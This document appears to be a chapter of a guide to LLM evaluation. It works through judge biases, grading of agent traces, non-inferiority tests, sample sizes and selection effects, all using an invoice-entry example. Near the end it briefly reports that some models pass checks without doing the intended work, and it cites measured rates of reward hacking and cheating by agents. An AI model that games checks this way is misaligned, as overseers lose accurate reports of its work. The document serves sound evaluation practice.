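Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favor related models. They used four families of open-weight models, each in two sizes, and no judge assessed its own outputs. Across 9,312 judgments, answers received an average of 6.7 percentage points more support (range 3.4 to 8.4) from a judge of the same family than from other judges. That average is more than the wholesaler's break-even loss. The judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, giving each token about twice the probability on average. When the researchers controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the preference, though the analysis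 can't establish the cause.

Breaking the judgment into yes-or-no questions reduces a model's bias toward its own outputs but doesn't eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues asked models to predict whether code would pass particular tests, then compared the predictions with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. On medical conversations, which have no answer key, it scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on an instruction-following test without removing it.

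Some judges don't favour their own outputs or those of their model family. In Pombal and colleagues' results, the two Llama judges scored their own medical answers relatively harshly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured outputs from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A developer therefore can't assume that a given judge is biased in a particular direction.

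If the wholesaler's strong model judges both sets of explanations, it will probably favour its own, and the company may reject a cheaper model that is good enough. If the cheaper model comes from the same family, the judge may score both too highly, which could hide important failures. Using a judge from a third family avoids the most obvious source of bias, but the company still needs to check the judge's error rates on both models' outputs.

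### Length and formatting

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points on a five-point scale, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and its position in the list. Some of this preference could be justified because the longer answers may have been more complete, but the doctors had not finished their own review when the study appeared.

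*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with versions in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. In a small human comparison of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Such preferences matter here because a cheaper model may write shorter or plainer text than a strong one. "The account number is new" might lose marks even though it contains everything the bookkeeper needs. The wholesaler can avoid much of this by requiring one plain sentence of at most 25 words and asking the judge only whether it gives the right reason. It can also test the judge by adding a harmless but useless clause to 20 correct explanations and 20 wrong ones. If any verdicts change, the judge's instructions need revising.

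### Comparing outputs side by side

A judge model or a person can compare both models' outputs for the same invoice and choose the better one, instead of grading each separately. This is useful for letters and summaries, where a reader may notice a difference that no checklist covers. The developer removes the models' names and any other clues to which model wrote each output, and puts both outputs in the same format.

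The order in which the judge sees the outputs also matters. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair to each judge twice, with the order swapped. The judge chose a different winner the second time in 55.4% of cases overall, and in 78.8% of cases when the judge was Gemma 2. A judge that picked at random would reverse itself only half the time, so indecision alone can't explain these rates. Across all the judges, the answer shown first won 77.8% of the time. If a developer always showed the strong model's output first, that output could win easily without being any better.

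The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders, counting a win if the same output wins both times and a tie otherwise. This cancels out the advantage of appearing first, but it also discards any real preference in the pairs whose verdict reversed. Developers should report the reversal rate with the result, because a comparison that ends mostly in ties provides very little information.

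Suppose the strong model wins 24 of 100 pairs of explanations in both orders, the cheaper model wins 16 in both orders, and 60 are ties. The strong model may be slightly better, but the wholesaler doesn't know whether the cheaper model's explanations are good enough. All 24 of its losing explanations could be acceptable, and both explanations in a tied pair could be wrong. Pombal and colleagues also found considerably more self-preference in side-by-side comparisons than in separate yes-or-no checks. The wholesaler should therefore use separate checks for the gate and have a bookkeeper read the cheaper model's 24 losses to see what the checks missed.

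### Grading the steps as well as the result

A model can reach the right result by a method that will fail next time. On the test invoice with a new account number, the bank account field should be empty. A model that compared the numbers and found a difference would pass, but so would a model that couldn't read the account number and left the field blank, provided it also set the status to "hold". A grader can tell which happened by reading the trace.

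Kundel and Chua suggest writing down goals for the outcome, process, style and efficiency of the run. A program can check whether the trace contains a particular command and whether the commands came in the right order. It can also count commands and tokens to catch a model that keeps repeating itself, and look for files that the model should have deleted. For the wholesaler, a sudden rise in tokens per invoice would be worth investigating even if every entry were correct, because it would reduce the saving from using the cheaper model.

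Checks on steps can be too lenient. Kundel and Chua's sample code looks for an installation command in the trace and passes as soon as the command starts, even if it then fails. They also suggest building and running the finished program, which would catch many such failures. The equivalent check for an invoice should confirm that check_total.py finished, that it received the three amounts printed on the invoice, and that the model acted on the script's result. Some models also learn to pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify.

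Checks can also be too strict. A grader that requires the model to read the date before the supplier's name will fail good entries. Using the strong model's own trace as a template can cause this problem, because the trace includes steps that make no difference to the result. The developer should require only the steps that the company would insist on if a person did the job, such as the bank account comparison.

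The wholesaler should report the two pass rates separately, because a combined score would hide the difference between them. If the cheaper model writes 96 of 100 entries correctly but skips the account comparison on 12 of them, its pass rate is 96% on results and at most 88% on that step.

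## Setting the pass rule and the number of cases

Once the graders have scored both models, the wholesaler has to decide whether the cheaper one is good enough. Suppose it has run each model once on a final test set of 200 invoices, drawn at random from recent mail. The strong model passes 184 and the cheaper model passes 178.

| | Cheaper model passes | Cheaper model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
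| Strong model passes | 168 | 16 | 184 |
| Strong model fails | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The cheaper model scores 89%, 3 points below the strong model's 92%. One model passes and the other fails on 26 invoices, so the discordance is 13%.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "as good"

Developers can check such a gap with McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on the same cases. It uses only the 26 invoices on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these invoices would be equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. In 26 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 happens about 33% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so this difference isn't significant.

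A non-significant difference does not show that the cheaper model is as good. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result is equally consistent with the methods being equivalent and with the test being too small. With only 20 invoices, the cheaper model could fail five that the strong model passes, a loss of 25 points, and McNemar's test would still find no significant difference. If the pass rule required only "no significant difference", a developer could pass almost any model by testing it on fewer cases.

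A very large test causes the opposite problem, because it can detect a loss too small to matter. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided McNemar test to check whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. On 25,282 benchmark questions, storing and processing some of Llama-3.1 8B's intermediate results with fewer digits lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, a loss very unlikely to be due to chance. The same change lowered the larger Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy by only 0.29 points, which was still statistically significant. At $5 a failure, that smaller loss would cost the wholesaler about 1.5 cents an invoice, too little to justify giving up a saving of $0.30.

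The method used by Kübler and colleagues is useful for catching damage from a change that should be harmless. Their results also show how much disagreement is normal. When they reran the unchanged model, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong, and different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. A high rate of disagreement alone does not mean that quality has fallen. One compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B differed from the original on 8.7% of questions with no detectable loss, while the version that lost 0.79 points differed on 9.0%.

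### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the cheaper model is worse by at least the margin. The company accepts the model only if the results make that assumption implausible. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) sets out such a test for replacing a reference model with one that is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret.

For each invoice, the developer writes down −1 if only the strong model passes, +1 if only the cheaper one passes, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the difference in pass rates. The developer then works out how far the true difference might be from it:

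```
difference         = (10 − 16) / 200       = −3.0 points
variance per case  = 0.13 − 0.03²          = 0.129
standard error     = √(0.129 / 200)        = 2.54 points
95% lower bound    = −3.0 − 1.645 × 2.54   = −7.2 points
```

The standard error is roughly how much the difference would vary if the company drew other samples of 200 invoices. The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and puts the bound below the true difference in about 95% of samples. With a margin of 5 points, the cheaper model passes the gate only if the bound is above −5. The bound is −7.2, so the model fails.

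The cheaper model failed, but the test was too small to show whether it is unacceptable. The corresponding upper bound is +1.2 points, so the cheaper model may even be slightly better than the strong one. The company keeps the strong model until it has better evidence.

The table applies both tests to three possible results.

| Invoices | Passed only by strong / only by cheaper | Difference | Significant difference? | 95% lower bound | Passes a 5-point margin? |
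|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 / 0 | −25 points | No | about −41 points | No |
| 200 | 16 / 10 | −3 points | No | −7.2 points | No |
| 1,000 | 80 / 50 | −3 points | Yes | −4.9 points | Yes |

In the last row, the cheaper model is significantly worse but still passes, because the company can be fairly sure the loss is no larger than it agreed to accept.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires stronger evidence, allowing a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. The wholesaler's lower bound would then be −8.0 points. The 5% limit seems reasonable for ordinary invoice errors, since the company can switch back if daily checks find too many.

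### Fixing the margin in advance

The margin should be based on the cost of failures. If the wholesaler expects to enter 20,000 invoices with the cheaper model, twice as many as it first assumed, the largest loss it can accept rises from 4.8 to 5.4 points, so it can set the margin at 5. A model that lost the full 5 points would save only about two cents an invoice. A more cautious company might therefore choose 3 points, but that requires a much larger test.

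Researchers don't always base the margin on cost. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when a search agent should have its results checked, fixed a margin of 2 points before its full run, and every test it could carry out then passed. But it chose 2 points partly because that was close to the smallest difference its tests could detect. A company that chose its margin this way could get a generous one simply because it had few invoices to test on.

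A pass rule can't reliably screen out a weak model if the company adjusts the margin to fit the results. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, compared a small coding model with a heavily compressed version of a larger one on 542 programming tasks. The small model solved 48 tasks that the large one missed, and the large one solved 45 that the small one missed. This put the small model 0.55 points ahead, with a lower bound 2.4 points behind. That result passes the study's 3-point margin but would have failed a 2-point margin. Patodiya says the 3-point margin was chosen after seeing the data, and reports that the study's main comparisons come out the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1, so readers can judge the result for themselves.

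Singh examined 16 claims, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only phrases such as "negligible" loss, and the other six gave their test result instead of a margin. None released the answers to individual questions, which a reader would need to repeat the comparison. The claims may well be true. Eleven gave enough detail for Singh to estimate how many questions a 2-point margin required, and ten of those had used enough.

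The company should also measure each new model's loss against the original strong model. If it replaces the model three times and each time allows a loss of 5 points from the previous one, the third replacement could score 15 points below the strong model even though every one passed.

### How many cases the test needs

The wholesaler can estimate the size of the test before running it:

```
n = 6.18 × discordance / margin²
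  = 6.18 × 0.13 / 0.05²
  = 322 invoices
```

The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.84)². The 1.645 gives a model that is worse by the full margin at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives a model exactly as good as the strong one an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. With only 200 invoices, an equally good model would pass about 62% of the time.

This assumes that there is no true difference. If the cheaper model is really 3 points worse, only 2 points of the margin are left, so the developer has to put 0.02 in the formula instead of 0.05, and the test needs about 2,000 invoices. With 200 invoices, that model would pass only about 20% of the time, even though the company would be happy to use it.

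| Discordance | 5 points of margin left | 3 points left | 2 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 344 | 773 |
| 13% | 322 | 893 | 2,009 |
| 20% | 495 | 1,374 | 3,090 |

A bookkeeper who spent a minute on each of 2,000 expected entries would need 33 hours and cost $1,000, more than the $600 the company spent on the skill and the eval. But the bookkeeper could check only the invoices where a program finds that the two models' entries differ, perhaps 300 of the 2,000. If the entries are identical, both are right or both are wrong, so the invoice adds 0 to the difference in pass rates. This shortcut doesn't reveal the models' actual pass rates or any mistake they share, so the company still needs a smaller set that somebody has checked in full.

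Kübler and colleagues save work in a similar way by removing questions that are unlikely to show a difference. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 on which its result never changed. Removing these cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 86% of the questions on which a compressed version of the model differed from the original. A developer who does this with invoices must still count the removed ones as ties, or the same 16 and 10 disagreements would look like a much larger loss in percentage points. The method is also riskier with an unrelated cheaper model, which may fail on invoices that the strong model always gets right.

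### Estimating discordance

The formula depends on the discordance, which few developers know in advance. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its original on the same questions. The median discordance was 12%, while the median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still differed on individual questions. Most of the disagreements cancel out in the total but still make it less certain, so a small difference in scores is a poor guide to how many cases a test needs.

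The difficulty of the task is also a poor guide to how many cases are needed. By Singh's figures, showing that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original takes about 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 749 on the harder GPQA. The two models typically disagree on 14% of MMLU questions and 4.8% of GPQA questions.

Singh's sample sizes are too low for the test he describes. He wants to show that two models are equivalent, meaning the compressed one is neither worse nor better by more than the margin. Because the result must pass on both sides, the formula should use 1.28 instead of 0.84, which raises its multiplier from 6.18 to 8.56. At Singh's sizes, a truly equal model would pass only about 60% of the time. The correction raises the number of questions typically needed for a 2-point margin from 1,855 to about 2,570, and some of the ten claims that seemed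 to have enough questions might fall short. The wholesaler doesn't mind if the cheaper model is better, so it can use 6.18.

All these figures come from compressed copies of a model, which usually behave much like the original. An unrelated small model may disagree with the strong one more often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many different models. The variance per case is often close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. For the strong model's 92%, that gives 0.074 and a test of 182 invoices, just over half the number the wholesaler needs. The rule is adequate for a first budget, but a pilot on the company's own invoices is better.

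The pilot has to be reasonably large. Five disagreements in the 40 cases set aside for choosing a model would give an estimated discordance of 12.5%, but the true figure could be from 4% to 27%. The wholesaler could plan for 20% and test about 500 invoices.

Standard sample-size calculators can also mislead developers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many shared questions are needed to detect the difference between two models with accuracies of 65% and 60%. The correct number is 1,028. With three of the five formulas and programs examined, a user who took the number for two separate groups and then applied the usual adjustment for paired data would get 515, about half of what the test needs. Each calculator was correct for its intended purpose, and the error came from combining the two steps.

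### Repeated runs and related invoices

Running each invoice several times doesn't make up for having too few invoices. Five runs of 200 invoices give 1,000 outputs, but the test still covers only 200 invoices. If too few of those are handwritten, more runs won't add any.

Wang separates the two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise because the test contains only some of the possible questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged. Suppose each accounts for half of the wholesaler's variance:

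```
                                      standard error   lower bound
200 invoices, one run each            2.54 points      −7.2 points
200 invoices, five runs each          1.97 points      −6.2 points
the same, counted as 1,000 invoices   1.14 points      −4.9 points
```

The last line is wrong, and the model would pass because of it. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would not fall below 1.8 points.

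Repeated runs are still worthwhile when new cases are expensive. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. The developer should average all the runs of an invoice into one score. Taking the best of five would overstate the quality of a model that enters each invoice only once in daily use.

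Related invoices cause a milder form of the same problem. If a model misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably misread the next invoice from that supplier. Hong and colleagues show that ignoring such groups understates the uncertainty. To correct this, they add up the results within each group and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between groups. If the 200 invoices came from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.2 within a supplier, the test would be only as informative as one with about 71 unrelated invoices.

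Similarities between questions on the same subject can change conclusions even on large tests. Kotawala compared models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The test was too small to separate four of the nine pairs reliably, and too small for six after Kotawala allowed for similarities within each of the 14 subjects. For the same reason, the wholesaler would learn more from one invoice from each of 200 suppliers than from ten invoices from each of 20, as long as the sample still reflects how much mail each supplier sends.

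A test set that oversamples difficult documents also measures the overall difference less precisely than its size suggests, because weighting each group by its share of the daily mail makes the ordinary invoices dominate the result. The wholesaler's earlier final set had 100 documents, half of them unusual. If discordance were the same in every group, that set would measure the overall difference about as precisely as 63 randomly chosen documents.

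### What five runs can show

In a sample comparison from Hugging Face's announcement of upskill, Haiku passes four of five runs with a skill, and a second model passes all five. The second model is labeled "sonnet" in one place in the output and "kimi" in another. The post suggests that Haiku with the skill may be good enough for some users and save them a lot of money.

If the five runs were five independent cases, the 95% interval for Haiku's true pass rate would run from 28% to 99%, and the other model's from 48% to 100%. These intervals are so wide that Haiku could be the better model or could fail most of the time.

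Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because each model attempts only three test cases, five times each. Haiku meets an average of 2.8 of the three requirements per run, so the difference between the models is one missed requirement out of 15. The five runs give some evidence of how consistently each model handles those three requests, but very little of how it would handle a fourth. A developer should use such a test only as a quick check that a skill loads and does roughly what it should.

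### When a test finds no severe failures

The wholesaler allows no wrong bank accounts in the test. Suppose the cheaper model makes no such mistake in 300 cases. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

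The type of case matters as much as the number. Only about three of 300 random invoices will have a changed bank account, so the company learns more about the failures it fears if all 300 have one. The original final set contained 15 bank account cases, and even with no failures in those 15, the failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

A 1% failure rate on changed accounts would still lose more money than the model saves. If one invoice in a hundred has a changed account and the model gets 1% of those wrong, the company makes one such mistake in every 10,000 invoices. At $20,000 each, these mistakes lose an average of $2 an invoice, while the model saves $0.30. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to the break-even rate of one in 67,000 invoices, the company would need about 2,000 changed-account cases without a failure. It could make them by editing account numbers, but 2,000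 edits of the same 20 invoices would mostly retest those 20 layouts.

The limit of zero therefore rejects bad models fairly well. A model that gets 5% of the changed accounts wrong would almost never pass 300 cases. One that gets 0.1% wrong would pass about 74% of the time, so the company still needs its account-number program and human approval to catch the errors of a model that passes.

### Choosing the best of many

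If the wholesaler tries several cheaper models or versions of the skill and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually be higher than the winner's true pass rate, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose every version has a true pass rate of 89%, and the wholesaler tests each on 40 invoices. If the results were independent, the best of four versions would score about 94% on average, and the best of 16 about 97%. In practice, similar versions tend to fail on the same invoices, which makes the effect smaller.

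Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the program selected on 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

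The wholesaler's situation is most like an experiment in which the model started with instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions used for selection, the reported gains on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but on new questions accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. A developer who saw only the reported scores would have kept rewriting the skill without improving it.

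Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, more than the wholesaler's whole margin. A small unused set can reveal a greatly inflated result, but confirming that a model is within 5 points takes hundreds of cases.

The bias also exists on large public tests. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the top score on each of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues adjusted to 78.3%. They could not reliably separate the top 13 entries. If several cheaper models score that close together on the wholesaler's choosing set, the company might as well take the cheapest to the final test.

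The company should put only one model through this test. If it tested five unacceptable models and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could reach 23%. Limiting each model's chance to 1% would keep the overall chance below 5%, but the test would then need about 520 invoices instead of 322.

The bias can also work against a new model. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies updates to a model that won an earlier selection. If a developer reuses the selection cases to test the update, the old model's score is inflated by luck, which makes an improvement harder to prove. Reuse can therefore be safe, and it saves money because the old model's results already exist. The proof requires the developer to fix the update method before seeing the selection results, and it covers tests for an improvement, not for a tolerable loss. The wholesaler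 selects its cheaper model and repairs the skill after looking at failures, so it needs new invoices for the final test.

### Looking at the results early

Suppose the cheaper model fails a test of 200 invoices, and the company keeps adding 50 more and recalculating until it passes. Each calculation is another chance to pass by luck. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that repeatedly checking results and acting on them makes the ordinary error rates invalid. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%.

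The company can check the results early if it plans to. Arviv and colleagues use a method from clinical trials that fixes the number of checks beforehand and sets a stricter threshold for each. With five checks, the threshold is about 1.6% instead of 5%. The test may stop as soon as the model clearly passes, or when it has little chance of passing. On a public benchmark of models that read images, stopping once the uncertainty fell to 2.5 points either way would have saved 80% of the cost. The saving is smaller if the result is close, because the stricter thresholds require more cases in total.

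A single calculation at the end is simpler for the wholesaler. It has a good estimate of discordance from its 200 invoices, which it can use to plan a new test.

### Writing down the rule

The company should write the gate down, with a date, before anyone runs the final test. It might look like this:

```
candidate        one cheaper model, one version of the skill
tested as        the full system, including escalation
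reference        strong model with its best skill

ordinary errors  500 new random invoices, one run each
  pass if        95% lower bound of the difference
                 is above −5 points
severe errors    300 invoices with changed bank accounts
  pass if        no wrong account in any entry
escalation       at most 15% of the random invoices

calculation      once, at the end, grouped by supplier
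```

The company tests the full system because that is what will enter the invoices. When the harness escalates a doubtful invoice to the strong model, the final entry usually matches the strong model's, so escalation reduces both the loss and the discordance. A system that escalated every invoice would pass easily but save nothing. The rule caps escalation at 15% because the largest acceptable loss falls to exactly 5 points at that rate.

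The rule should also name the exact statistical method, because close results can depend on it. Patodiya tested at four model sizes whether compression lowered scores by less than 3 points. A model passes such a test if its p-value is below a chosen limit, usually 5%. Patodiya raised the p-values because running several tests makes a pass by chance more likely. At two sizes, a standard test for paired results gave an adjusted p-value of 5.1%, while another method gave 4.1% for the same data. With a 5% limit, both models would have failed under the first method and passed under the second.

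## What a pass shows and what it does not

Suppose the wholesaler runs this gate's test. With escalation, the cheaper model enters 455 of the 500 random invoices correctly, and the strong model enters 460. The cheaper model is 1 percentage point behind, and the 95% lower bound on the difference is −3.4 points, within the 5-point margin. It also enters no wrong bank account on the 300 invoices with changed accounts. The finance director hears that the model has passed and concludes that the quality of the ledger will not drop.

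The result describes 800 invoices that the models have already entered. The director's conclusion is about the next 20,000, and it follows only if several other things are true:

```
The cheaper model passed the test.

A company that relies on a pass in its invoice test is making several assumptions. It assumes that the test invoices resemble future ones and that there were enough of them. It assumes that the grader measures what the company needs and that nobody tuned the system to the test. It also assumes that it will run the same system it tested and that the test left out nothing that matters.

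So the quality of the ledger will hold.
```

If one of these premises is false, the ledger may still turn out well, but the pass is much weaker evidence that it will.

### Whether future invoices will resemble the test

The best evidence that the test set resembles future invoices is how the wholesaler picked it. A random sample of November's mail should resemble December's, unless a large supplier changes its layout or the wholesaler starts buying abroad. Before switching, the wholesaler can compare the test set with the latest month's mail by supplier, currency and document type. If scans have risen from 4% to 10% of the mail, it can reweight the results, provided the test included enough scans to give a usable pass rate for them.

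A person's sense that two documents are alike is weaker evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The questions in a group need the same ability and differ only in details such as names or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, its failures were usually all on one question (in 61% to 85% of such groups, depending on the model).

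Different models often failed the same question. For one spatial reasoning question with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version at least once. That version was failed in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three had 11 failures in total. A model could similarly read eleven of a landlord's monthly invoices correctly and fail on the twelfth because of a detail that no bookkeeper would notice.

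People are also poor judges of what will be difficult for a model. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions. The people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest areas. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A bookkeeper who tests a model on invoices that seem difficult to her may therefore pick the wrong ones, and the models' past failures are a better guide.

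### What an average can hide

The wholesaler chose 500 invoices to measure the average loss, and a sample that may be large enough for that may still be far too small to measure the loss for any one supplier. Suppose one supplier sends 2% of the invoices, so the test contains about ten of them. If the cheaper model fails every invoice from that supplier and the strong model reads them all correctly, the overall loss is only 2 points. That is within the margin, but it means 80 wrong entries a month for that supplier.

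*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured how much an average score can hide when a company moves from one OpenAI model to the next. The study compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on instruction following. Each model answered each question 50 times, for 135,000 answers in total. Only the model name changed between requests.

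They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance after correcting for testing many questions at once. To check the method, they shuffled the two models' answers to each question 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. This produced essentially no reliable changes, so the changes in the table are very unlikely to be noise.

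| Upgrade | Test | Change in average | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
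| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, results got reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. In the six rows where the average rose, results got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. The highest share was on the instruction test in the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where results got reliably worse on 25 questions while the average rose by 1.9 points. A company whose tasks were mostly like those 25 questions would have gotten worse results by upgrading.

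These were all upgrades, so the results show what averages hide but not what happens when moving to a cheaper model. Xu and Wu also chose tests on which the models scored above zero but below perfect, which probably makes the shares higher than in routine work. All three models came from one company.

The 50 runs were essential because no statistical test could have confirmed any of the 457 reliable changes in the table from one answer per model. When Xu and Wu drew one answer at random for each model and question, only 87 of the 202 reliable declines appeared as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 questions went from right to wrong without a reliable decline.

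The wholesaler's gate runs each invoice once, which is enough to measure the average. But if 21 of the 500 invoices passed only with the strong model, the company can't tell which of them the cheaper model would fail repeatedly. Running those 21 ten more times on both models would cost about $95. If the cheaper model keeps failing on the same few, a bookkeeper can check whether they share a supplier or layout, and the harness can send those invoices to the strong model.

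### Success on every run

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. If a model succeeds on 95% of runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds on five in a row only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774).

| Success on one run | All of 5 right | All of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |

This matters when one result depends on several entries. A supplier's statement with five invoices matches the ledger only if all five entries are right.

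The multiplication gives too low a figure for repeated runs of the same input, because a model tends to fail again where it failed before. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model and calculated how often a model would answer correctly in every one of several runs. The table shows four of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning setting.

| Model | One run | Four runs of the same question | Four runs of all four related questions |
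|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If failures had been independent across runs, Haiku 5.5 would have got all four runs of the same question right 49% of the time. The actual figure was 76.3%. Failures on related questions were much closer to independent, which is why scores drop so steeply in the last column. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single runs but averaged 86% when all 16 runs had to be right.

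The stricter standard also widens the gap between large and small models. Haiku 5.5 is 10 points behind Fable 5.2 on single runs and 32 points behind when all 16 runs must pass. A developer who sees only the first figure may underestimate how often people will find the cheaper model unreliable.

These percentages don't apply directly to invoices, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed and tested the models without tools. But the kind of error is relevant. Mistakes in seeing accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and under the 16-run standard, Haiku 5.5 scored 45 points lower on questions with images than on text alone. The wholesaler should therefore report results for scans separately from results for PDFs that contain readable text. More reasoning may not help with the scans, since moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added 42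 points on mathematics and symbol problems but only 3 on vision.

Because the company enters most invoices once, the average error rate determines most of its costs. Consistency matters when a supplier sends the same invoice by email and by post. If the model reads the number as 2026-1183 the first time and 2026-1188 the second, a program that looks for duplicates will miss the copy and the company may pay twice. Running the cheaper model four more times on 50 of the test invoices would cost $10 and show how often its entries change.

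### What the grader counts

As in the school mathematics test, a stricter or looser scoring rule can change the conclusion. On Xu and Wu's instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under the strict rules. When the same answers were scored under looser rules, which allow some differences in formatting, the gap was only 0.04 points. A company needs the strict score if its software reads the output, but the loose score may be more relevant if a person does.

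Expected answers can be wrong even when experts write them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The wholesaler also risks having the same mistake in both its skill and its tests.

A bookkeeper's check of the passed entries can catch some of these errors, but the company should also ask the other people who use the ledger what they need. If the tax adviser needs the delivery date, which isn't one of the ten fields, the entries will lack it even if the model gets a perfect score.

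### Fitting the system to the test

If the gate is dated and the final test uses invoices that arrived after work on the skill ended, there is good evidence that nobody changed the skill to fit the test cases or chose, from several candidates, the one that scored best by luck. Publishers of public tests take similar precautions. Kelly and colleagues, for example, released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

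The model itself can inflate the score by reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Models differ in how often they do this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The average rate over 25 scenarios was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

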